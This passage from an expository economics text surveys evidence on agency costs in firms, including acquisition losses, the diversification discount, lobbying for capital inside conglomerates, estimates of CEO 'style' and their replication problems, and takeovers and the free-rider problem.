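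Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, questioned whether the cash had run short at all. If a company can invest only as much as its cash flow allows, then

investment = the smaller of desired investment and cash flow.

If a company wants to invest $80 million and its cash flow falls from $100 million to $70 million, it must cut investment by $10 million, which is less than the $30 million fall in cash flow. A company that cuts investment by more than its cash flow falls must have another reason. Schnure, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, found that only 12 of the 26 companies cut investment by less than their cash flow fell. Seven cut it by far more than the fall, and one increased it. The remaining six cut investment even though their cash flow rose. DuPont's cash flow, for example, rose by over $750 million from the year before, but the company cut investment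 by $309 million.

The companies also had plenty of money in reserve. Their combined cash and liquid securities rose by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion. More than half of the companies bought back shares, and 12 sold bonds to the public.

This is strong evidence against the idea that costly outside finance forced the cuts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that managers had been spending too freely, since even a rich company may become stricter when its main business is in trouble. But Schnure also doubts that the other units had been investing too much in 1985. Only 5 of the 39 had invested more than their pretax income, compared with 69 percent of firms in the same industries. That comparison is rough, because whether they invested too much depends on what the projects were worth, which the accounts do not show. Overconfidence could also explain the results, if the fall in oil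 prices made executives more cautious about everything. The study is therefore better evidence that a company's businesses depend on one another for money than that the money was wasted.

### Losses from acquisitions

Acquisitions are among the largest investments that managers make, and the change in a buyer's share price reflects how investors value the deal. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, added up the changes in buyers' market value when companies announced acquisitions. From 1998 through 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. In all of the 1980s, they lost $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar.

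A buyer's loss can be the seller's gain if the buyer pays too much. In the 1980s, the acquired companies' shareholders gained more than the buyers lost, so the deals created value overall. But from 1998 through 2001, buyers lost $134 billion more than sellers gained, according to the working paper version of *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*.

A small number of deals by companies with extremely high share prices caused the total loss. Without them, the buyers' shareholders would have gained, so these totals do not describe a typical acquisition. The type of target also mattered. According to *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, buyers lost 5.9 cents per dollar on publicly listed companies over a 20-year period, but gained overall when they bought subsidiaries of other companies.

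Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation for the large losses than costly outside finance or free cash flow. A chief executive whose share price has soared may believe he can make any acquisition work. If he is sincere, he is making a mistake rather than serving himself, and giving him more shares would not correct it. Costly outside finance is a poor explanation because companies with very high share prices can raise money easily. Free cash flow doesn't fit well either, since Jensen's theory concerns mature companies with few prospects, and investors expected these buyers to grow quickly. Investors may also have taken the bids as a sign that the buyers' shares were overpriced, in which case part of the fall would have come eventually without any deal. Jensen came to treat overvalued shares as a separate source of agency costs, as *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* recounts.

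### The diversification discount

Acquisitions outside a company's industry can turn it into a conglomerate, a company with several different businesses. Jensen expected these acquisitions to do worse than others. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of diversification by comparing a conglomerate's market value with what its businesses, or segments, would be worth if investors priced them like specialized companies. The difference is called the diversification discount.

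Suppose a company has yearly sales of $300 million from pumps and $100 million from software. The median specialized pump maker has a market value, including debt, equal to its yearly sales. For software firms the median is twice yearly sales. Then

estimated value = (300 × 1) + (100 × 2) = $500 million.

If the company's actual value is $430 million, its discount is 70/500, or 14 percent. Researchers can make the same calculation with assets or earnings instead of sales.

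In *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, Maksimovic and Phillips (2006) review the two studies that made this discount well known. Lang and Stulz (1994) compared companies' Tobin's q for each year from 1978 to 1990. They found that companies with two segments had a lower q than similar specialized firms, but further segments made little difference. Company size and research spending did not explain the gap. Berger and Ofek (1995) used multiples like those in the pump example and estimated a discount of 13 to 15 percent for 1986 to 1991. The discount was smaller when a company's segments were in related industries.

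Berger and Ofek also looked for causes of the discount and found that it was larger at companies that invested heavily in industries with a low q, as Jensen's theory predicts. It was also larger when one segment was losing cash, perhaps because the others were supporting it. Published accounts only partly show how headquarters divides money among divisions. Maksimovic and Phillips found a different pattern in census records of individual plants, where conglomerates' segments invested less in their existing plants than specialized firms did, although they acquired more.

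### How much of the discount is real

The pump company's $70 million discount could arise without anyone wasting money. Suppose the pump company was worth $300 million when it bought the software business. The software business was already weak, and the pump company paid only the $130 million it was worth. The combined company is worth $430 million, as much as the two were worth apart. The calculation still shows a 14 percent discount because it values the software business as if it were a typical software firm.

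Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (2002) found that companies' values fell relative to their benchmarks after they expanded through acquisitions, but much of the fall occurred because the businesses they bought were already selling at a discount. Companies may also diversify because their original industry is declining, so a low value could be the cause of diversification rather than its result. When Campa and Kedia (2002) accounted for the reasons companies choose to diversify, the discount shrank, and in some estimates it became a premium. Lang and Stulz had already been cautious about which caused which. In their data, firms that later diversified already had a lower q than those that did not, though not a lower one than other firms in their industries.

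The data have problems too. Companies decide how to divide their business into segments, and the main commercial database assigns each segment an industry code. Villalonga (2004) compared these codes with census records and found that over 80 percent did not match the segment's largest industry. If the pump company's "software" is really a kind of business that sells for 1.3 times its sales, the estimated value falls to $430 million and the discount disappears. When Villalonga used census records to define the businesses, the discount in her sample became a premium. However, a company that makes its own inputs counts as diversified in her records, so the premium does not necessarily mean that investors like unrelated acquisitions.

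Researchers don't agree on the size of the remaining discount. The simple comparison gives 13 to 15 percent, while the corrected estimates range from a smaller discount to a premium. Maksimovic and Phillips conclude that companies' own choices about when to diversify can explain the discount without any waste. Most of these estimates also use data from before 1997, when new accounting rules changed how American companies report their segments, so the 13 to 15 percent figure is a poor guide to what diversification costs shareholders today.

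## Competition for money among a company's divisions

A specialized company raises money from banks and investors, but a conglomerate's divisions usually have to get theirs from headquarters, an arrangement economists call an internal capital market. Division heads compete for this money with proposals, forecasts and personal influence, so how headquarters divides it is the most direct evidence of whether a company's divisions work toward different goals.

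### Influence costs

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1988) studied what happens when employees can lobby whoever makes a decision that affects them. The lobbying takes time away from useful work and may distort the decision. Economists call these losses *influence costs*. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) count misallocated funds and managers' efforts to make themselves hard to remove as influence costs.

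Suppose two division heads want the same $10 million for investment, and each would give up as much as $1 million of his division's profit to get it. Lobbying takes each head $200,000 worth of staff time. If neither lobbies, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the money. A head who lobbies alone raises his chance to 80 percent, and if both lobby, the chances return to 50 percent. Lobbying therefore adds 30 percentage points to a head's chance whatever the other does. That is worth $300,000 to him, more than the staff time, so both lobby. The company loses $400,000 worth of staff time, and neither head is any more likely to get the money than if neither had lobbied.

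Division heads can waste time trying to influence headquarters even when headquarters isn't fooled. In a 1992 model by Margaret Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, the company still makes the right investments. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) explain in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that the only loss in that model is the time division heads spend trying in vain to stop headquarters from shrinking their divisions. The problem is worse in divisions with poor prospects, so a company may do better to sell them.

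Headquarters can also remove the reason to lobby by limiting its own discretion. In the example, it could split the $10 million equally and refuse to hear arguments. If choosing between the two proposals would have added $300,000 to profit, the equal split leaves the company $100,000 better off, because it saves $400,000 in lobbying. The rule works only if the division heads believe headquarters will make no exceptions.

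Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, give another reason for headquarters to limit how much money it moves between divisions. A division head who likes having money to invest will work less hard to earn it if headquarters is likely to send it to another division. Headquarters can therefore weaken the company even if it always picks the best project.

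*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2025) reports a 2010 survey of 115 finance chiefs at diversified European companies. About 26 percent said they sometimes restricted a division's investment to the cash it had generated itself. The share was 41 percent at companies that reported serious conflicts with division heads and 18 percent at the others.

### Sending money to the best projects

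Letting each division keep the cash it earns can lower the company's returns, because the division with the most cash may not have the best projects. Suppose division A can invest at a return of 20 percent and division B at 5 percent. Moving $10 million from B to A earns the company an extra $1.5 million a year. Headquarters may spot this opportunity even when outside investors cannot, because it knows more about both divisions.

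Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that even a selfish chief executive would usually shift money from weaker projects to stronger ones. An empire-builder may invest too much in total, but for any given total he would rather run a more valuable company. Stein's model also implies that internal capital markets may work better in fairly focused companies.

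If Stein is right, a chief executive's having the wrong goal does not fully explain why a company would regularly favor its weak divisions. One chief executive might have a pet project, but chief executives in general have no obvious reason to prefer weak divisions to strong ones. Scharfstein and Stein therefore looked to the division heads for an explanation.

### Placating the head of a weak division

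In their model, a division head divides his time between running his division and improving his chances of getting a job elsewhere, for example by giving speeches and attending industry conferences. A good outside offer lets him demand more from the chief executive, who would lose output if he left. In another version of the model, he makes himself hard to replace by hiding information or keeping accounts that no successor could understand.

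The head of a weak division has more reason to spend work time seeking outside offers, because his division would have produced little in that time. The head of a strong division would lose more output. He also enjoys running a large, growing business, so he is less likely to leave. He might attract better offers, but they do not matter if he would turn them down.

The chief executive can keep the weak division's head by paying him more or by giving his division more capital. Shareholders would prefer a higher salary, since it wastes no capital. But the chief executive may have to pay that salary from a budget he could otherwise spend on things he likes, such as travel. Higher salaries also lower reported profit, which may reduce the chief executive's bonus or the price at which he can sell his shares.

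Suppose each division head receives benefits equal to 5 percent of his division's output, and the chief executive receives benefits equal to 5 percent of the whole company's output. Investing $1 million produces $1.2 million in division A and $1.05 million in division B. If the chief executive moves $1 million from A to B, the company loses $150,000, but he loses only 5 percent of that, or $7,500. B's head gains $52,500 in benefits, so the chief executive can cut B's head's cash pay by that amount.

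As he moves more money, A's best projects go unfunded and B's projects get worse. He stops when his own loss from the next dollar equals the salary it saves. If a division head's benefits are a fraction *d* of his division's output and the chief executive's are a fraction *c* of the company's, he stops at the latest when

output of the last dollar in A ÷ output of the last dollar in B = 1 + *d*/*c*.

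With both fractions at 5 percent, the last dollar in A can produce up to twice as much as the last dollar in B. If the chief executive bore the whole loss (*c* = 1), the ratio could not exceed 1.05.

The distortion also depends on the divisions being unequal. If both are weak, both heads demand more, so the chief executive saves nothing by taking capital from one to placate the other, and instead pays both in cash and invests efficiently. If both divisions are of medium strength, each head may look for outside offers only because he expects the other to do so and take some of his capital, even though both would be better off if neither looked.

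### Buying cooperation

In *The Cost of Diversity*, Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) offer a different explanation, in which headquarters serves the owners but has limited power over the divisions. A division can make investments that help the whole company, or defensive ones that earn less but keep other divisions from taking its income. Giving a weak division more capital can make it more willing to cooperate.

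In a simplified example, division A has $90 million of capital and division B has $10 million. By using common parts, they could save the company $4 million a year. They would divide the savings in proportion to their capital, so B would get $400,000. If B developed its own design instead, it would gain $1 million a year, all of which it would keep. B's head therefore chooses the separate design, and the company forgoes $3 million a year.

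Headquarters now moves $15 million from A's 20 percent projects to B's 5 percent projects. B holds a quarter of the capital, so its share of the joint savings rises to $1 million, just enough to win its head's cooperation. The move costs 15 percent of $15 million, or $2.25 million a year, and brings in $3 million, which leaves the company $750,000 better off. In general, headquarters should pay this price only if

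gain from cooperation > (A's return − B's return) × amount moved.

In this case the limit is $20 million. If B had started with only $2 million of capital, it would have needed another $23 million, at a cost of $3.45 million a year, and headquarters should not have made the transfer. A transfer can thus be too expensive when the divisions are very unequal, and without one the weaker division invests defensively. Promising B a larger share of the savings would be cheaper, but a headquarters with limited power may be unable to enforce that promise.

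An outsider would see both companies fund projects that return 5 percent and leave projects that return 20 percent unfunded. The owners would approve of this transfer if they knew what it achieved, but they would object to the one in Scharfstein and Stein's model, where the chief executive uses the owners' money to avoid spending his own.

### Published accounts

American companies report sales, investment and profit for each segment. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz (1998) used these figures to show that a segment's investment depends partly on the cash flow of the company's other, unrelated segments, as Lamont found for oil companies. This support did not depend on whether the receiving segment had the best opportunities in the company, though it should have if headquarters were picking winners.

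Rajan and colleagues studied diversified American companies from 1979 to 1993. Compared with specialized firms, these companies invested more in industries with poor prospects and less in industries with good ones. The misallocation was greater in companies whose divisions differed more in their prospects, as both models of failure predict.

Evidence on share ownership favors Scharfstein and Stein's explanation. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein 1998) found that conglomerates' investment in a division hardly responded to the prospects of its industry, though it responded more where top managers owned more of the company's stock. Rajan and colleagues' model does not predict this, because headquarters in that model already acts for the owners.

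By 1994, only 53 of the 165 conglomerates Scharfstein studied were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, and their investment came to resemble that of specialized firms. Of the remaining 57, other companies had bought 55 and two had gone into liquidation.

All these studies judge a division's prospects by the market value of specialized firms in its industry, which can mislead. If a conglomerate owns an old paint factory and most specialized firms make profitable new coatings, a small budget for the factory may be wise even though it looks like neglect. Judith Chevalier (1999) argued that such differences between conglomerates' divisions and specialized firms could bias the results. The segment data also contain the industry-code errors that weaken estimates of the diversification discount.

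Robert Gertner, Eric Powers and Scharfstein (1999) answered Chevalier by following the same divisions before and after their parent companies spun them off. The divisions' investment responded much less to industry prospects before the spin-off than after. Comparing each division with itself rules out lasting differences between the divisions and other firms as the explanation. Selection could still bias the result, because companies choose which divisions to spin off and when, and they may choose those that headquarters has managed worst.

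### One conglomerate's own records

Internal records avoid some of these problems because they show what each unit asked for as well as what it received. For *Opening the Black Box*, Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner (2010) obtained five years of planned and actual allocations from a worldwide conglomerate with 5 divisions and 22 business units. They measured each unit manager's power and connections from his profile and a questionnaire.

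Glaser and colleagues found that every unit manager at the company they studied systematically budgeted for more capital spending than his unit carried out. When the company had a cash windfall, powerful and well-connected managers received larger shares and increased investment about 40 percent more than less powerful managers did. Neither differences in ability nor the way the company assigned managers to units explained this.

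The final version of *Opening the black box* (2013) reports that the powerful managers invested too much and that their units performed worse afterward, which counts against the explanation that headquarters favored them because it trusted them with good projects. This is strong evidence that influence misdirected money in this company, though we can't tell from one conglomerate how common the problem is. Scharfstein and Stein predicted that the extra money would go to weak divisions, but here it went to managers with connections.

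### What executives report

In 2006, Graham, Harvey and Puri surveyed executives about how they divide capital among divisions (*Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, 2015). The table gives the share who rated each factor as important. Net present value is what a project's future cash is worth today, minus its cost.

| Factor | US chief executives | US finance chiefs | Chief executives elsewhere | Finance chiefs elsewhere |
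|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by net present value | 79% | 70% | 76% | 70% |
| Division manager's reputation for delivering | 71% | 66% | 61% | 64% |
| Senior management's "gut feel" | 48% | 37% | 38% | 36% |
| Corporate politics | 10% | 23% | 18% | 36% |
| An even balance across divisions | 7% | 6% | 14% | 18% |

Finance chiefs were about twice as likely as chief executives to say that politics mattered. The two groups mostly worked at different companies, so their answers mostly concerned different decisions. But a chief executive may also be reluctant to call his own decisions political, or may not notice when someone has influenced him. The weight given to a manager's reputation could reflect either useful knowledge or favoritism. Most of the American chief executives ran private companies, and the median company had only two divisions, so the answers may be a poor guide to large conglomerates.

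The European companies in Hoang and colleagues' study were all diversified, and more than half had sales above €1 billion. Of their finance chiefs, 84 percent said they at least sometimes moved money from divisions with plenty of cash to divisions with better opportunities. But 47 percent said they at least sometimes spread capital more evenly than financial criteria warranted, and only 12 percent did so often or always. Evening out allocations was more common among those who regularly moved money to the best opportunities (52 percent) than among the rest (22 percent).

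The survey then asked the 54 finance chiefs who evened out allocations for their reasons. Only 13 percent rated retaining division managers as an important reason, which is Scharfstein and Stein's explanation, and 20 percent wanted to prevent opportunistic investment, as Rajan and colleagues proposed. The most common reason, at 37 percent, was that allocations convey information about a division's future. If headquarters cuts a division's budget sharply, its head may conclude that the division has no future and stop trying. Nearly a third of the 54 rated none of the proposed reasons as important.

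These answers are evidence against both models as general explanations. They aren't conclusive, because a finance chief who gives a troublesome manager a larger budget may not think of it as a payment to keep him.

### Padded forecasts

Division heads can win capital by overpromising as well as by lobbying. Nearly all the finance chiefs in Hoang and colleagues' survey received detailed financial forecasts with investment proposals, but only about a third considered them fairly reliable, and about half said they were usually too high. Some of the excess may be honest optimism, but 56 percent of finance chiefs agreed that division managers tried to influence allocations, and the same share agreed that the managers preferred to run larger divisions. Only 11 percent thought the managers would work harder if their divisions were independent companies, so finance chiefs saw laziness as a much smaller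 problem than competition for resources.

More than half of the companies responded by requiring a higher return than their cost of capital. Suppose capital costs 10 percent and division heads usually exaggerate returns by 5 points, so headquarters approves only projects with a forecast of at least 15 percent. A head who honestly forecasts 12 percent loses a good project that he could have gotten approved by exaggerating. The higher requirement therefore gives honest heads a reason to exaggerate too.

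Other remedies rely on evidence or incentives. In the survey, 69 percent of companies put weight on information that headquarters could verify, and 44 percent on audits after the investment. Only 13 percent considered it important to rotate managers between divisions, a remedy implied by Tirole's model of secret bargains. On average, 39 percent of capital spending did not need headquarters' explicit approval, and the share was smaller where finance chiefs reported serious conflicts.

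### Disputes over internal prices

Divisions that trade with each other also compete over *transfer prices*, the prices one division charges another. Suppose one division can make an extra motor for $60, and another can put it into a pump that sells for $130 and has other costs of $50. The company gains $20 by making the pump. At any motor price between $60 and $80, both divisions profit, and a higher price only moves profit from the pump division to the motor division. The time the division heads spend arguing over the price is therefore purely an influence cost.

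The loss is larger if they fail to agree. If the first division insists on $85 for the motor, the second would lose $5 on each pump, so it makes none and the company gives up the $20. The second division might instead buy the motor from an outside supplier for $68. It would then save money by its own accounts, but the company would spend $8 more than it needed to.

If the first division has spare capacity, headquarters could order it to charge what an extra motor costs to make. But the division's head knows that cost better than headquarters does, and he would make no profit on the motors, so he has a reason to report $70 when the true cost is $60. Overstating the cost this way is another form of budget padding. Studies of investment budgets do not measure how much companies lose through such disputes.

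Tying the heads' pay to the profit of the whole company would reduce the conflict, because neither would gain much by moving profit from one division to the other. In Hoang and colleagues' survey, 73 percent of finance chiefs considered this kind of pay important for getting truthful forecasts, a larger share than for any other remedy. The figure was 78 percent at companies with two or three lines of business and 66 percent at those with more. That fits Holmström's model of teams, in which each member's share of what his own effort adds shrinks as the team grows.

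## How much individual executives change what a firm does

Division heads compete for the favor of whoever runs headquarters, so how a company spends its money may depend on who that is. Suppose a chief executive buys competitors for eight years, and his successor stops and pays the cash out to shareholders. An observer who had concluded that the company's objective was growth would have been describing the first chief executive's objective. If replacing one person can change a company's policies this much, its apparent objective is partly that of whoever runs it. Such a company might act as one agent in any given year but not be the same agent ten years later.

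### Following executives from firm to firm

A company may have large debts because its chief executive likes borrowing, or because companies of its kind borrow a lot. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, separated these explanations by following executives who worked at more than one firm. In simplified form, they estimated

policy = year effect + firm effect + *b* × (the firm's current circumstances) + manager effect.

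The manager fixed-effects method gets its name from treating an executive's effect as the same at every firm. Suppose a firm's debt is usually 24 percent of its assets but averages 30 percent under one executive. He then moves to a firm where debt is usually 34 percent of assets, and it rises to 40 percent. His estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

Bertrand and Schoar searched lists of top executives at large American companies from 1969 to 1999. In a sample of about 600 firms, they found slightly over 500 executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. Only 117 of them had moved from one chief executive's post to another. The others were mostly finance chiefs, heads of subdivisions and other senior managers.

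The table's first three columns of figures give the percentage of variation in each policy that the equation explains. The last column gives the fraction of an executive's deviation from the expected policy at his first firm that reappeared at his second.

| Policy or result | Without manager effects | With chief executives | With all top executives | Fraction that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
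| Investment in plant and equipment | 91 | 94 | 96 | 0.05 |
| Number of acquisitions | 25 | 28 | 36 | 0.49 |
| Debt | 39 | 39 | 41 | 0.40 |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65 | 71 | 72 | 0.80 |
| Overhead relative to sales | 46 | 83 | 83 | 0.14 |
| Return on assets | 72 | 74 | 77 | 0.31 |

The estimated differences between executives are large. An executive at the 75th percentile raised his firm's return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by as much. For acquisitions, the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles was nearly one a year, compared with an average of 0.7 a year per firm.

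The overhead figures show why a better fit is weak evidence of a personal style. Chief executives seem to explain a very large part of the differences in overhead, but only 14 percent of what was unusual at an executive's first firm reappeared at his second. In the debt example, if the second firm's debt had stayed at 34 percent, the method would still have given the executive an effect of about 3 points, the average of 6 and 0, and the equation would still have fitted better than before. The last column is therefore the better guide, and its evidence for a personal style is much stronger in dividends and acquisitions than in overhead or ordinary investment.

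### Whether the board wanted the change anyway

Boards do not hire executives at random. A board that has decided to buy competitors will look for someone with experience of acquisitions. Acquisitions then rise when he arrives, as they did at his last firm, but they might have risen under anyone the board hired. In that case, the change in policy reflects the board's objective rather than his. The board might also be wrong about him, if he worked at his last firm during a wave of mergers that he did nothing to cause.

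Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge this and do not claim to measure the causal effect of executives. They did, however, test the timing by pretending that each executive had joined his second firm three years earlier than he did. If the firm's policies had already been shifting toward the ones he favored, the false dates would also have produced an effect, but they produced almost none. This makes it unlikely that executives merely joined changes already under way, but a board could have decided on the change and waited for the new executive before starting it.

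A better test uses departures that the board did not choose. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared how widely changes in policy varied after such departures with how widely they usually vary at other firms. Comparing averages would hide real styles. If one new chief executive raises debt by 8 points and another lowers it by 8, the average change is zero, even though both have changed their firms a great deal.

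After executives left for reasons outside the board's control, firms' policies varied no more than usual. *Managers Who Lack Style*, an early version of the study that Small (2011) posted, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. Departures due to death, health problems or, in some tests, natural retirement had no significant effect on asset growth, investment, debt or profitability.

Firms' policies changed more than usual when an executive's departure was not accidental, and the changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues suggest that executives have styles that affect their firms, but that boards anticipate these styles when choosing among candidates.

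This is good evidence that many companies can keep their policies when they lose a chief executive. It is less conclusive about what an executive could do if free to impose his preferences, because only the departure is random. The board still picks the successor, and a board that liked the old policies can pick someone similar. Investors, however, do not expect continuity. Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg (2003) examined 872 changes of chief executive between 1979 and 1995 and found that share prices became more volatile afterward, even when the old chief executive left voluntarily and an insider replaced him, and that volatility rose more after forced departures. Investors may have been unsure about the successor's ability as well as his plans.

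### Executives assigned to the wrong firms

Another check is to apply the method to made-up careers. Fee and colleagues took chief executives who had moved to the same post at another firm and randomly assigned each one to a new employer they had not joined, repeating this 1,000 times. The usual statistical test still found highly significant manager effects, and for some policies the typical result was stronger than with the real careers.

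Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's study and mostly got weaker results. When they randomly reassigned managers to firms in the data, the estimated manager effects were generally as strong as with the real assignments. They conclude that much of what manager effects appear to explain may be a statistical artifact.

False careers can produce such effects because a company's policies tend to stay high or low for several years. A false five-year term will often coincide with one of these stretches, and a test that treats each year as separate evidence counts the same stretch five times. *Broken Effects*, a paper on this problem in management research, ran simulations that produced far too many false positives when this persistence was ignored. Bertrand and Schoar tried to account for it, for example by repeating their analysis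 with a single average for each executive at each firm, but Fee and colleagues consider the usual test inappropriate for detecting executives' effects.

*Faulty Logic?* (2023), a post on an econometrics blog, objects to the reasoning behind the scrambled careers. Its author simulated 100 firms and 100 chief executives who did affect their firms. The test statistic was 162 with the true careers and about 50 with scrambled ones, and both were highly significant. Reassigning chief executives doesn't remove the real ones' influence from the data, so the estimated effects of the scrambled ones include some of it. A significant result with scrambled careers therefore doesn't prove that the effects in the real data are false.

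The objection is correct, but the method still has a problem. In the simulation, the true careers gave a result three times as strong as the scrambled ones, whereas in the real data they generally did no better. Chief executives also mattered far more in the simulation than lasting differences between firms did, so if their styles were weaker, true careers would be harder to tell apart from scrambled ones. The usual test therefore cannot show that executives have a style, though they may still have one.

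### Deaths and hospital stays

An executive's death comes at a time the board did not choose, but it also brings in a new executive. To see what happens when the same person is less able to do the job, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2010) also studied deaths in the families of Danish chief executives in the working paper *Do CEOs Matter?* Firms' performance declined after the death of a chief executive and after the death of a chief executive's spouse, parent or child, but not after the death of a board member.

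Bennedsen and colleagues (2020) studied how chief executives' hospital stays affected 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. They compared each firm's results over time under the same chief executive, so the way boards match executives to firms could not explain the result. A 10-day stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of its average. Investment and growth fell too, and financial distress became more likely.

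That is a large effect for ten days, but a hospital stay usually means a much longer absence from work. Danish employees who weren't hospitalized missed an average of seven days of work a year, while those who spent four to six days in the hospital missed 39.

Poor performance might also make a chief executive sick, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the test with only those illnesses that medical researchers do not link to stress. Chief executives might also postpone treatment until business is slow, so the researchers tried only the deadliest diseases, which few people would leave untreated. Both tests gave similar results. Because executives of thriving firms might hurry back to work, the researchers also used the usual length of stay for each illness across the country. The effect also held at firms that kept the same chief executive afterward.

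When other senior managers went to the hospital, the effect was about half as large as when chief executives did. The effect of a chief executive's hospital stay was larger for younger chief executives and in fast-growing firms, family firms and firms with no board. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, describes the companies as small and medium-sized. The figures may not apply to large listed companies, which have more people who can take over.

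This is the strongest evidence that chief executives matter, but it addresses a narrower question than Bertrand and Schoar's. It shows that a firm does worse when its chief executive is away, not that it would act differently under another healthy one. Even if every chief executive in Denmark had identical skills and goals, their absences could hurt their firms just as much.

### Why estimates of the CEO effect disagree

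Researchers often try to measure executives' importance as the share of differences in firm performance that chief executives account for. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they attribute the same differences to different causes.

Suppose firm A earned 12 percent under one chief executive and 8 percent under the next, while firm B earned 6 percent and then 2 percent. The variance of these four figures is 13. The gap between the firms' averages contributes 9, and differences within each firm contribute 4. A researcher who credits the gap to the firms will attribute 4/13 of the variance, or 31 percent, to chief executives. But perhaps firm A earns more only because its board always picks better people, in which case chief executives account for all of the variance. If luck caused the changes within each firm, chief executives may account for none of it.

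When no executives move between firms, researchers cannot separate the effects of executives from those of firms, because a firm's estimated effect includes the average quality of its chief executives. *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance* applies a method that links firms through managers who have worked at more than one of them. If the same manager ran firms A and B, the difference between his results at the two estimates the difference between the firms. Researchers can then compare everyone else who ran either firm, including those who never moved.

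The whole comparison may then depend on one person's results in a few years. If he had bad luck at B, everyone else who ran B will look better than they were. Errors like this make executives appear to differ more than they do, since

variance of the estimated effects = true variance + variance of the errors.

If true effects typically differ from the average by 1 point and the estimates are typically wrong by 2 points, the estimated variance is 1 + 4 = 5, five times the true variance. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) warns that this bias can be substantial even with very large numbers of workers and firms if too few workers change firms. The bias also tends to hide the extent to which good workers go to good firms.

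Economists first developed corrections for overstated variance in studies of wages. In one example from *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018), the correction reduced the estimated variance of firms' effects on pay by a fifth, from 0.0304 to 0.0243. The overstatement is probably worse in studies of executives, because few chief executives ever run a second company.

How much executives matter also depends on the outcome, so no single percentage can describe it. In Bertrand and Schoar's study, adding chief executives to the statistical model explained no more of the variation in debt, but 37 percentage points more of the variation in overhead. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) used the same approach and also found manager effects on how strongly a firm's shares respond to movements in the whole market.

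### Skill or aims

Even a reliable estimate of an executive's influence would not measure slack, because it would not separate disloyalty from lack of ability. A chief executive whose firms earn 3 points less than expected may be pursuing his own goals, or he may be loyal but bad at his job. Shareholders lose the same amount either way, but a better contract might help only if he is disloyal.

Executives can choose different policies while having the same aims. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue that executives differ because they have paid attention to different things and become expert in them. Owners may choose an executive because they want that expertise. Training may also matter. Bertrand and Schoar found that chief executives with a business degree based investment more on Tobin's q and less on the cash available, which is roughly what Jensen wanted managers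 to do. Even a large difference in style may cost shareholders nothing. According to *Does the Market Value CEO Styles?*, chief executives who began their careers in a recession invest and borrow less than others, but their firms earn a similar return on assets.

Some of Bertrand and Schoar's results do look like agency costs. Executives who made more acquisitions tended to have lower returns on assets but higher total pay. Executives with better effects on performance were also more common at firms where large shareholders owned more of the stock. Large shareholders may choose better executives or supervise them more closely. But the measure of ownership was crude, and these correlations depend on the same manager effects that the scrambled careers cast doubt on.

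Share price reactions to chief executives' deaths give more direct evidence of a problem. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that many chief executives reduce shareholder value, and that it tends to rise when old ones die. The price changes also predicted changes in the firms' operating performance, so investors seem to have known which chief executives were doing harm. The directors probably knew too, and they had the authority to act. Some may have judged that a dismissal would cost the firm more than it gained. Others may have wanted to avoid a quarrel, which is slack on the board's part, in addition to the chief executive's own failing.

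## Takeovers, buyouts and activist shareholders

When a board keeps a harmful chief executive, shareholders can sell their shares. If enough want to sell, the price falls until an outsider can profit by buying the company and replacing him. Robin Marris expected this threat to limit managers' pursuit of growth, and the takeover laws of the 1980s were meant to weaken the threat. Takeovers also provide evidence about agency costs, because each one puts the same assets under new owners.

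### The market for corporate control

Henry Manne (1965), in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, argued that control of a company is a valuable asset, apart from any monopoly profit or savings from larger scale. His argument depends on share prices closely following how well managers run their companies. Suppose a company has 10 million shares, which trade at $70 each but would be worth $100 under good managers. A raider who buys them all at $80 and installs good managers gains $200 million, and the old shareholders gain $100 million. Manne thought the market for corporate control gave small shareholders the power and protection that Berle and Means believed they had lost.

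Jensen reported in 1984 that shareholders of target companies gained 30 percent on average from takeovers. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* takes this as a sign that managers had seriously misused the companies' assets, unless the buyers lost as much as the sellers gained. But buyers may also pay a premium because the two businesses fit together, so some of the gain may have come from combining businesses rather than from removing slack. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) found that 72 percent of the assets in hostile takeovers ended up with companies that owned similar assets.

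### The shareholder who will not sell

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that the raider may be unable to buy the shares at $80. A shareholder may own too few shares to affect the outcome. If the bid fails, her shares are worth $70 each whether or not she agreed to sell. If it succeeds, each share she kept is worth $100, while each share she sold brought only $80. She therefore keeps her shares. If all shareholders reason this way, the bid fails, even though they would all have gained if it had succeeded.

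The raider could offer $100, but then the sellers would get the whole improvement, and he would lose whatever he had spent finding the company and planning the changes. If that work costs $20 million, he does not bid, and the company misses an improvement worth $300 million.

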